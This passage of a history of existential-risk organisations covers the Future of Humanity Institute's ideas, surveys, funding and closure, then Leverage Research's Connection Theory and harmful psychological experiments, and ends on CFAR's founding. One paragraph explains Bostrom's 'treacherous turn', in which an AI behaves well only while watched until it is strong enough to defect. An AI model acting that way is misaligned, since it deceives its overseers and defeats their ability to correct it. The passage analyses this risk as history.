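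Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected from inside the institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that companies could get superhuman performance from a collection of AI services, each with a limited job, without building a single agent with goals of its own. He thought this was also closer to how engineers and businesses work. Sandberg believes Drexler anticipated much of what came later. This is partly true, since companies sold AI as a service and customers used it for one job at a time. But the companies built those services on a few very general models, which they later turned into agents.

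The fifth step is the hardest to answer. A system that behaves well only because it expects to be watched could seem safe until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". One would expect clumsy early systems to give themselves away, so that developers could learn from their mistakes. In Bostrom's scenario, developers do fix each failure they can see, but they also notice that cleverer systems cause fewer accidents and conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. A system that was only pretending would fit the same pattern. The worry is serious and hard to test because no amount of good behaviour can rule it out. Researchers would have to look inside the system, or catch a weaker one attempting the turn.

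### A race between careless teams

Developers may add to the danger by hurrying. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote about AI arms races, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) later turned the problem into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Shulman worked on the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

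- Each team has a level of skill, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

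A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, the teams are about equally skilled, and whoever takes the most risks will win.

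Armstrong and colleagues first considered the case where no team knows any team's skill, including its own. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a level of safety that no team would want to change as long as the others kept to it.

1. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
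3. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
4. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, and a greater role for skill makes it less likely.

Now suppose that every team knows how skilled the others are, and that the most skilled team leads the next by a margin *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up holds back only if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. When the top two teams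 are almost equally skilled, the leader takes almost no precautions.

There is also a middle case in which each team knows only its own skill. Weak teams then take large risks and strong ones take smaller risks. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum skill *μ* | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
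|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, teams behave most safely when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Whether it is then better for them to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

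Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between competitors, merging projects and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They were more cautious about secrecy, which might keep teams ignorant of one another's progress but would also make it harder for them to trust each other and reach an agreement.

The model assumes that the first AI decides everything and that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. In a LessWrong discussion headed *ai arms race*, a reader objected that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to be useful at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Customers punish companies for products that misbehave in obvious ways, but they can't punish flaws that nobody has noticed, which are the ones Bostrom worried about most. The model's case in which nobody knows anything was a fair description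 of 2013, when people had little idea how hard AI would be. AI companies now publish test scores with each new model, which puts them much closer to the case where everyone knows who is ahead.

### Asking the experts

In 2011 the institute asked people at the Winter Intelligence Conference when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Only 35 answered, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050. Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised several of the institute's AI conferences, ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people asked, from four groups, replied. To avoid loaded terms such as "singularity", they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

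| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attended conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

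The respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of such machines by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075, with a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. On average, they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%.

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. This made little difference to the predicted dates, but these groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were around three times as high as those of the most cited authors. Only 29 of those authors replied, so their average is uncertain too. The respondents also did not predict especially well where progress would come from. When asked which approaches would contribute most, more chose cognitive science (48%) than artificial neural networks (40%).

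Katja Grace, who worked with the institute, began a series of much larger surveys with its researcher Owain Evans and others. Her group, AI Impacts, surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

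In answer to one question in the 2023 survey, respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. People who choose to attend events on the subject are far more worried. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5% in answer to a slightly different question. This is a good reason to put more weight on Grace's surveys than on the figures that Müller and Bostrom collected at conferences.

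The title of the newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also describes the future they expect as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results don't make the forecasts reliable, and Sandberg doubts that experts can predict such things well, but they do show how much opinion in the field has changed since Karnofsky took the field's silence as a reason for doubt.

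### More money than it could spend

After *Superintelligence* was published, the institute no longer had to take whatever grants it could get. Its researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

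The institute grew to about 40 people, and staff could start their own teams. One team worked on biological risks. Another, the Global Priorities Project, was a joint venture with the Centre for Effective Altruism that advised on setting policy priorities and on how governments should handle unprecedented technological risks. It held a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry and in 2017 published a report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. The report urged governments to prepare together for severe engineered pandemics and to agree rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

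Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to lead research on AI governance, the study of how laws, companies and international agreements should manage AI. His team became the institute's largest. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both spent time at the institute, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback while working elsewhere. This method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and every major chatbot company came to use it.

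Yet much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The faculty had few administrators to handle new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. It sometimes made exceptions, but contracts were short and people kept leaving. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

### The closure

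Staff had complained about the university's procedures for years. They invented a unit of administrative work called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after the donor and the university had approved it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at the institute and wanted to extend it to warn countries about a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university could not easily accept money meant for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

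The faculty had its own grievances. Institute staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty got the bills, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. By then the institute was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals that other philosophers would cite, while the institute wanted ideas that could improve the world.

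Some of the sharpest criticism of the institute came from people who had worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed it before he helped start the Cambridge centre, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom said set the institute back by about a year. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which staff say was poorly received.

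In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, at the age of 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur when describing how others would hear the claim. He published the email himself with an apology that called it disgusting, though some of his staff found the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted the apology as sincere.

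Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. In its own statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it decided to close the institute after doing so, and that it recognises the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough, so almost everything known about the dispute comes from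 the institute's side.

The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the quarrel, although it may have made the institute harder to save. The staff were also partly to blame. Sandberg admits that they did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take their messages. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, outlasted them. Bostrom had protected his researchers from the university so thoroughly that they had few allies there when they needed support.

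Ord gave a eulogy for the institute at a pub in Oxford, saying that it had far outlived the three years Martin first paid for. Many of its former staff now work for AI companies, governments and research groups. Ough notes that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with an entirely different staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI.

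## Leverage Research and the attempt to improve the world through psychology

The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute both studied dangerous technologies. The philosopher Geoff Anders thought the more basic problem was that people did not understand themselves or one another well enough to solve anything very difficult. He founded Leverage Research in January 2011 to change that. At its largest the group had about 45 people, many of whom lived together in Oakland, California. Anders broke it up in June 2019, after some members suffered badly during its psychological experiments. A much smaller organisation with the same name and leader now studies the history of science.

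### A plan in about ten boxes

The journalist Lydia Laurenson, in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), describes a diagram of Anders's plan. The diagram has about ten boxes joined by lines, starting with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ending with "Improve the world as much as possible". In between, Anders would figure out how individual minds work, use that to understand groups and whole societies, decide what the best society would look like, and gather the people and money to bring it about.

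He says he settled on this course in his teens. He admired revolutionaries such as Lenin and Gandhi, but he noticed that many revolutions were bloody and some failed, so he concluded that he should understand the world before trying to change it. Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* also inspired him. In it, a mathematician who can predict the behaviour of societies sets up a secret group of scientists to shorten a coming dark age.

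When Anders asked Jaan Tallinn for funding, he argued that the main obstacle to solving the world's most stubborn problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour, and that money, ambition and technology mattered less. Tallinn gave $100,000, and Peter Thiel later gave several times as much.

This argument has some merit. People often know how to solve a problem but still fail to cooperate on it, as when AI companies race each other. But psychologists have studied human behaviour for well over a century, so it was not obvious what a few young philosophers and programmers could add. Anders answered that academic psychology had never become a real science. The plan also had many stages, each of which depended on the success of the one before. If there were five stages, each with an even chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 3% chance of working. Anders said the group had a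 backup plan in case it could not learn much about the mind.

Anders introduced Leverage to LessWrong in January 2012. Leverage had grown from six members to more than twenty in a year, and over half of them came from the community around LessWrong and the Singularity Institute. Anders (2021) recalls visiting the institute in March 2011 and then teaching at rationality workshops until 2014.

Anders described several projects in the introduction, beginning with existential risk. Leverage had studied which methods best persuade people to take the risks of AGI seriously, and had begun a detailed analysis of how an AGI might cause a catastrophe. It aimed to understand AGI and other global risks comprehensively, then draw up and carry out plans for responding to them. Another project was to find ways to raise human intelligence. Members were also developing rationality training, testing theories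 of the mind and investigating how ideas spread. Whereas the Singularity Institute had organised all its work around a single danger, Anders wanted to make the world much better by the most effective means available, and preventing catastrophe was one possible means.

### Connection Theory

Anders had devised his own theory of the mind, Connection Theory, in 2008, before he founded Leverage. It starts from the idea that each person has a few basic goals, or "intrinsic goods", that they want for their own sake. Jasen Murray, who led the research on the theory in 2012, reported that the goals found so far mostly concerned relationships with particular people, membership of groups, social acceptance and pleasure. Some people also had a goal for the whole world, such as universal peace. Two rules then connect the goals to everything else a person does and thinks:

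- People do what they believe will lead to their basic goals.
- People respond to evidence by changing their beliefs in the simplest way that fits it, except that they will not accept a belief that makes a basic goal look unreachable.

Suppose a musician's basic goal is to be admired by her friends, and she believes they will admire her only if she plays well. If a critic calls her playing dreadful, the theory predicts that she will find a reason to dismiss him and that arguing with her will not help. But if she comes to see another way to keep her friends' admiration, she can admit that the critic was right. The theory's general method for getting rid of a bad habit or a false belief is therefore to find out what goal it protects and provide another way to reach that goal.

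To do this, a researcher drew a chart of the person's mind. The boxes contained actions and beliefs, and arrows showed which ones the person expected to lead to which, up to their basic goals. This "charting" took around twelve hours of conversation. The theory did not cover emotions, so Leverage's members used other ideas for those.

Anders estimated in 2012 that only about 15% of the group's effort went directly into Connection Theory, one of its seven main projects. The theory received much of the attention because it was one of the best-developed parts of Leverage's website, and because a better understanding of the mind was so important to the plan.

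### The man who played video games

One LessWrong reader asked how anyone could prove the theory wrong. A researcher can learn people's basic goals only from what they do and say. If someone then behaves in a way the theory rules out, the researcher can conclude that the person had different goals all along.

Anders replied with an example from a chart on Leverage's website:

1. A man sometimes plays video games and tries to improve at them. At other times he plays without trying to improve.
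2. From the chart and the theory, Anders predicts that if the man comes to believe he can reliably be cool, as he himself understands coolness, he will stop the idle playing. He may still play in order to improve.
3. Somebody gives the man advice designed to make him cooler, and waits until he reports that he can now reliably be cool.
4. If he reports that he still plays idly, Connection Theory is false.

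This prediction is definite and could fail, but it tests several things at once, including the theory, the accuracy of this chart and the man's reports about himself. If it fails, a defender of the theory can blame the chart. Anders admitted as much in a longer answer, saying that people can save almost any theory by adding complications and normally give it up only when the complications make it less elegant than its rivals. He had rarely needed to change his mind about anyone's basic goals, and he said that having to do so often would be a serious warning sign.

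A success would not prove much either, because people who become more confident may drop idle habits for many other reasons. Suppose the man has a 90% chance of stopping if Connection Theory is right and a 60% chance if common sense is right. If he stops, the odds in favour of Connection Theory rise by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If he carries on, they should fall by a factor of 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1), but only if nobody redraws the chart afterwards.

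Anders had also tested the theory on himself. For at least two years before January 2009, he had wasted one to three hours a day reading news websites. Using his chart, he predicted that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that didn't interfere with his other goals, including his social acceptance and his relationships with his family. He made the change and stopped. He also credited the theory with enabling him to work more than 13 hours a day for over two years, and expected that others could do the same.

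In the discussion under *A critique of Leverage Research's Connection Theory*, P. J. Eby, who helped people change their habits, was unimpressed. Eby pointed out that therapists routinely ask what a person gains from a bad habit and then look for a substitute, so a good therapist might have predicted the same result. Anders himself acknowledged that willpower could explain the result. Another reader said that people often invent a self-help technique that works for them but for hardly anyone else.

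Yudkowsky remembered asking Anders in person what the theory predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied that he could not make simple predictions about people in general, only about an individual whose chart he had drawn. Eby objected that anyone who spends many hours learning about one person's beliefs should predict that person better than a stranger would, whatever theory they hold. Anders's successes were therefore evidence for the value of detailed information but hardly any for Connection Theory. This is the best objection in the debate, and Leverage could have answered it only by comparing its charts with equally long interviews by people who did not use the theory.

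### False but useful

Muehlhauser, who had just become head of the Singularity Institute, had doubts about how Anders had arrived at the theory. It cited almost no cognitive science and seemed to him to come from philosophy, personal anecdote and everyday ideas about the mind. Anders had even written that Connection Theory as stated is false if physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is true. Murray later explained a related difficulty. The theory described how goals and evidence change beliefs but left out the brain, so it did not account for injuries or drugs that change a belief directly. Murray thought it would be easy to add an exception for such cases.

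Anders replied that Leverage's members had many different views on method, and that only two or three shared his. He said of Connection Theory, "I believe it is false; my concern is with how useful it is." Muehlhauser responded that the theory's web page gave a very different impression.

There is nothing wrong with using a false theory. Engineers still use Newton's physics, which is false for objects that move close to the speed of light, but they know roughly where it fails and have excellent evidence that it works everywhere else. Muehlhauser similarly argued later in 2012 that advice based on a sound theory is more likely to work for new people than advice based on a wrong one. He suspected that all the benefit came from spending twelve hours clarifying one's goals with an experienced guide, and suggested that Leverage could offer that under a catchy name and drop the theory. One reader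 disagreed with him about theory and thought that therapists learn what works by measuring results and following up with patients, whatever the academic backing, though Muehlhauser's view also required someone to measure results.

Murray accepted that the published evidence was not persuasive and said the real research had not yet begun. The plan was to train many researchers until they could produce the same chart from the same information, and then begin large-scale testing. This was the right place to start, because if two researchers draw different charts of the same person, the predictions depend on the researcher.

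Murray also tried to show that the theory could explain known biases. In one well-known study, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Murray attributed this to people donating mainly for social approval, which doesn't increase much when they save more birds. That may be true, but the theory was flexible enough to explain a different result too. If people had offered a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, a researcher could have said that their basic goals included the welfare of the whole world.

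The large-scale tests had still not appeared a decade later. In its own history of the project, Leverage Research (2023) says it is still working to give outsiders its tools so that they can test its hypotheses. Long before that, *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence* had reported that people far from the San Francisco Bay Area often imagined a bold research programme making steady progress, and had warned newcomers to effective altruism not to put too much faith in it.

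### Why Leverage gave up on AI

Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, remembers telling recruits that they could work on whatever they liked if they were clever, kind and driven enough. His examples included making AI go well for humanity and ending ageing and factory farming. But according to Laurenson, most members soon ruled out AI because they concluded that nobody could pursue it safely.

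Leverage Research confirms this, saying that between January 2011 and June 2014 the group considered AGI as a research focus and rejected it as "too risky". In the same period it rejected drugs and brain technology for raising intelligence because they seemed unlikely to work soon, and research on sleeping less because it was too difficult for the likely benefit. This decision on AGI is compatible with Freeman's offer because researchers chose their own topics, and the group ruled out subjects more by losing interest in them than by forbidding them. By 2015 new members were reading a summary of what to take seriously about AI as part of their training.

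Neither account makes clear whether the group had rejected building AGI, research on making it safe, or both. The 2023 history lists AGI among projects that might improve themselves once started, which suggests that the founders had at least considered it as a tool for improving the world. The Singularity Institute had once hoped to build AGI. When its founders saw the danger, they decided that somebody had to work on making AI safe, whereas Leverage's members decided not to work on it.

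Leverage's choice to work on psychology rather than directly on AI safety is defensible, because safety research can speed up AI by helping people build more capable systems. MIRI later stopped publishing most of its results for that reason. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018 and joined Leverage the next year, had also considered working on AI safety and worried that it might do harm by bringing AGI closer. But other people were going to build AI whether or not Leverage took part. Leverage could contribute to safety only indirectly, and only if its psychology worked, by producing wiser and more capable people who would handle every technology better.

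Freeman had been giving half his salary to people who worked on AI, but after meeting Anders he gave the money to Leverage instead.

### The 2013 summit and the quarrel over recruits

Leverage's most lasting contribution to the wider community was probably the EA Summit, which it first held in 2013 in its own house in Oakland. Thiel and Karnofsky appear in a film of the event, and Peter Singer joined by video. Leverage held another summit in 2014 and then handed the conferences over to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose EA Global events grew out of them. From 2012 Leverage also ran THINK, a project that helped people set up local effective altruism groups.

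According to Hesketh-Rowe, Leverage had decided that the existing organisations would never give enough priority to growing the movement. Those organisations worried that rapid growth might damage effective altruism or its reputation, but Leverage thought the worry was overblown and went ahead without them. Hesketh-Rowe apologised in 2019 for this "adversarial" approach and said Leverage should have kept trying to talk. The movement soon adopted large conferences and local groups, so Leverage seems to have been right about the demand for them.

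Leverage also hoped to find recruits. It sent staff to effective altruism events with lists of people to approach, and helped the Centre for Effective Altruism run the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme in which young people could develop their projects. Leverage hired four of the 18 fellows. One applicant described spending about 25 minutes of the interview learning "belief reporting", a technique Leverage had developed in 2014 for finding out what one really believes. The interviewers then asked the applicant to say aloud, without thinking, what would happen to humanity. The applicant felt humiliated and manipulated, and another confirmed having had a similar interview. An interview is a bad place for such an exercise because applicants who want to be accepted can hardly refuse.

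### Self-improvement, secrecy and money

In June 2014 Leverage decided to concentrate on training people with methods based on its psychology, and turned down an offer of a $10 million venture fund to do so. Its members thought that learning more about the mind would help them improve themselves, which would in turn make them better at learning about the mind. Leverage Research calls this the "human self-improvement cycle". It applies I. J. Good's argument about intelligent machines to people.

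It also has the same gap, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. People are at a disadvantage compared with programs, which can rewrite their own code and run on more computers. A person who has learned to concentrate better still has the same brain and the same 24 hours in a day. Members thought they could see the cycle working, but they were judging their progress with methods they had invented themselves.

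The belief in a possible explosion also made Leverage secretive. From April 2012 it restricted what members could tell outsiders, partly because it feared that somebody would misuse a powerful method of changing minds. When Anders apologised in 2018 for the group's lack of openness, he said that Leverage had tried to explain itself in 2011 and 2012, that people had not understood, and that he had decided to get on with the research. The group later had copies of its old website removed from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine because critics were using an old plan to spread conspiracy theories. Hesketh-Rowe acknowledged that the removal had only encouraged them.

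*Leverage Research* (2018), an anonymous critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected what outsiders could find out about the organisation. Leverage spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016, and an associated charity, the Institute for Philosophical Research, spent another $310,000. Leverage's own spending averaged about $400,000 a year, a little over a third of what MIRI was spending in the middle of that period. In 2017 Leverage spent $388,000. By Leverage's own later count, the non-profit side of the whole project cost $3.8 million over eight and a half years and took about 140 person-years of work. Even if some of that work was for companies that funded themselves, the time that many able people gave the project was clearly worth more than the money it spent.

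The critic listed Leverage's larger outputs as Connection Theory, help for altruists who wanted to be more productive, early thinking about which causes to support and what might endanger the movement, a contribution to a class on clarifying one's goals, and the summits. The list included no work on AI. Leverage's website had seven blog posts. One commenter cared little about rumours that Leverage was "shady", but thought it had "achieved extraordinarily little" for a group that had many full-time staff and had existed for most of a decade.

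Leverage's defenders mostly had some experience of its training. Hesketh-Rowe found the introspection techniques extremely useful, and relayed a rough estimate that Leverage and its sister company, Paradigm Academy, had trained about 400 people briefly and 60 in depth. Another former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism attended a weekend run by Paradigm and found it surprisingly useful. They still didn't think Leverage was a good use of the movement's time or money, but considered the hostility towards it unwarranted. As of 2018, it seems that many people had enjoyed the training and felt better for it, but nobody outside the group could tell whether Leverage had discovered anything.

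### How the experiments went wrong

Some people at Leverage reported striking results. Freeman had always felt uncomfortable walking past strangers. He and a colleague charted the feeling and traced it to his beliefs about how society decides that some people are creepy. As those beliefs changed, he felt waves of relaxation, and afterwards he was noticeably less anxious in public. A researcher who had suffered severe headaches since she was seven charted her beliefs about them, and eight years later she told Laurenson that the headaches were much better. In 2017 several members used charting to improve their scores at Super Hexagon, a computer game that requires very fast reactions.

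Anders argued that such results could be trusted without controlled trials. If someone took a pill, floated off the ground and came down five minutes later, and the same thing happened with a second pill, they would not need a trial to know that the pills worked. Tyler Alterman, who had left academic psychology because so many of its findings failed to replicate, found this persuasive. He and his colleagues began to look for effects too large to miss.

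The argument is correct about floating, because people never float without a pill. But anxiety and headaches come and go on their own and respond to attention and expectation, and players of a computer game get better with practice. A feeling can change greatly for reasons unrelated to the theory of the person trying to change it, and scientists invented control groups for cases like this.

The sessions could also be frightening. People sometimes shook for hours, or screamed and cried without knowing why. By 2016 recruiters were warning candidates that the techniques seemed to cause twitching, severe depression, paranoia and nightmares, among other effects. Few of the staff had professional training in psychology or therapy, but they lived and worked together and in effect acted as one another's therapists. Anyone who wanted to stop had a lot to lose, because the leaders controlled the buildings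 where many of the staff lived, and some of the foreign staff depended on their jobs for their visas.

Leverage then adopted more powerful methods. From about 2015 a donor introduced members to teachers of energy healing and "bodywork", a form of alternative medicine based on touch. Members combined these with charting to reach parts of the mind that had seemed inaccessible. On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled practitioners, called a meeting about safety. She had listed headaches, fever, nausea and fear among the after-effects, and her colleagues added panic attacks, temporary paralysis, ringing in the ears and rashes. She recommended slowing down. She says Anders rebuked her afterwards for making people less willing to experiment. He says he thought she and her friends were trying to keep bodywork for themselves. Leverage also needed to impress its donors. In 2017 Anders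 had promised one that within three years it would find or create ten "masters", people of outstanding ability.

In 2018 members also began what Leverage now calls intention research. During sessions, people had vivid images or sensations that seemed to have a will of their own. They named these "intention objects", and a few people called some of them demons. Some members came to believe the objects could spread between people like an infection. They grew afraid of catching them from colleagues and began to avoid people in other teams. One group asked a member, Tee Barnett, to stop seeing a good friend because he was supposedly passing on objects without knowing it. Barnett refused and left the group.

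Freeman proposed a test of a related claim, that people could sense information about one another from several feet away. He suggested putting somebody on the other side of a wall and asking the person being tested whether anyone was there. If a coin toss decided each time whether somebody would be present, a person who was guessing would get ten answers right in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The test would have taken an afternoon, but his colleagues brought him other examples instead, and he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information.

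People who already slept too little and watched their own minds for hours a day now had reason to fear their friends, which is enough to explain what happened next without any infection. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long essay describing "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and symptoms of post-traumatic stress that continued after she left.

In his first reply, Anders called the essay basically honest and said it had taken incredible courage to write. He blamed his own arrogance, which had led the group to dismiss useful advice from ordinary sources, and thought that shutting out society had left room for "extreme and harmful narratives". Leverage then held an inquiry into its own past, which found that most people's experiences had been positive but that three to five of the roughly 45 members had very negative ones. In 2023 the organisation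 accepted that Curzi had suffered, but disputed much of the essay's substance.

Three to five people out of 45 is 7% to 11%, a high rate for a workplace. The rate was probably higher among those who did the riskiest research, since the inquiry's figure also covers people who had little to do with that research. Leverage was also investigating itself. Crotteau and James Dama, another member of the psychology team, took part in the inquiry and later felt it had whitewashed what happened. They told Laurenson they had not fully recovered.

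Other former members dispute parts of Curzi's account, including her description of some sessions as séances, though they admit they used the word. Laurenson found little evidence for Curzi's belief that at least one person had had a psychotic breakdown. Professional fact-checkers reviewed Laurenson's article, but Laurenson is a close friend of Dama and more open than most journalists to spiritual explanations. Supporters and critics still agree that the experiments frightened and harmed some people, and that the work continued for about a year after staff had listed the symptoms at a meeting.

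Several former members still value what they learned. Freeman believes his colleagues were pursuing something real and would eventually have tested it properly. Leverage Research recommends "In Defense of Attempting Hard Things", an essay by a former member, Cathleen, as the most accurate account, although it also counts her among those who had very negative experiences.

### From minds to the history of electricity

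Leverage kept photographs of its staff on a wall, grouped by team, because people changed projects too often for anyone to keep track otherwise. On 30 June 2019 Anders gathered everyone in front of the wall, told them that the project no longer worked, and cried as he took the photographs down. Staff had a month's notice.

Later that year Hesketh-Rowe attributed the decision mainly to management problems. The teams had grown apart, and many people had joined for the freedom and did not want to be directed. The 2023 history accepts this and adds two causes. Anders could inspire people and raise money but had little skill at managing people, and the intention research had divided the teams and seemed to be harming some researchers. Leverage had set out to understand how people cooperate but could not get its own members, who numbered fewer than fifty, to do so. Its own history acknowledges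 this and presents it as evidence of how hard the problem is.

Anders kept the name and, at first, a staff of about five. The new Leverage studies how sciences begin. By 2023 it had published five of a planned thirteen case studies from the early history of electricity, including one on William Gilbert's experiments around 1600 and one on the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Academic journals had accepted two related essays. To avoid depending on a few rich people again, it limited donations to $10,000 a year from an individual and $50,000 from an organisation, with an exception for $135,000 a year from the Thiel Foundation. By June 2022 it had also received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Leverage Research*.

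The new work bears on the old because Leverage suspects that psychology and the other social sciences have struggled by copying the methods of mature sciences such as physics, when they should be exploring freely, as the first students of electricity did. This may be true, and it would partly excuse the way Leverage once worked. But a charged Leyden jar shocks anyone who touches it, whether or not they believe in electricity, and Leverage's psychologists never found an effect like that.

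Anders told Laurenson that he was still following his original plan.

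## The Center for Applied Rationality and training people to reason better

Leverage tried to make people more capable by using its founder's own theory of the mind. The Singularity Institute also hoped to do this, but relied more on published research about judgement and on Yudkowsky's essays. In the summer of 2011 it ran a one-week Minicamp, followed by a ten-week Boot Camp. The Minicamp's full title, "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", linked better thinking to the institute's own cause from the start.

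In 2012 the training programme became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). This suited the institute, which was giving up most work other than research. Anna Salamon left her job as a research fellow there to run CFAR. By the start of 2013 CFAR was a charity that relied entirely on its own funding, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

### Why people worried about AI taught reasoning

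Salamon had started working on AI risk in 2008. In CFAR's fundraising appeal of December 2025, she recalled that perhaps twenty people then worked on the problem, for hours that added up to about five full-time jobs. With so few people available, it may seem odd that one of them spent the years from 2012 to 2020 on a training centre. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. People cannot learn by trial and error how to prevent extinction, so they have to reason their way to the answer.
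2. Human reasoning goes wrong in predictable ways, especially on unfamiliar questions.
3. Training can make people better at it.
4. People who reason better will choose more important work and do it better, and some of them will join the effort to reduce existential risk.

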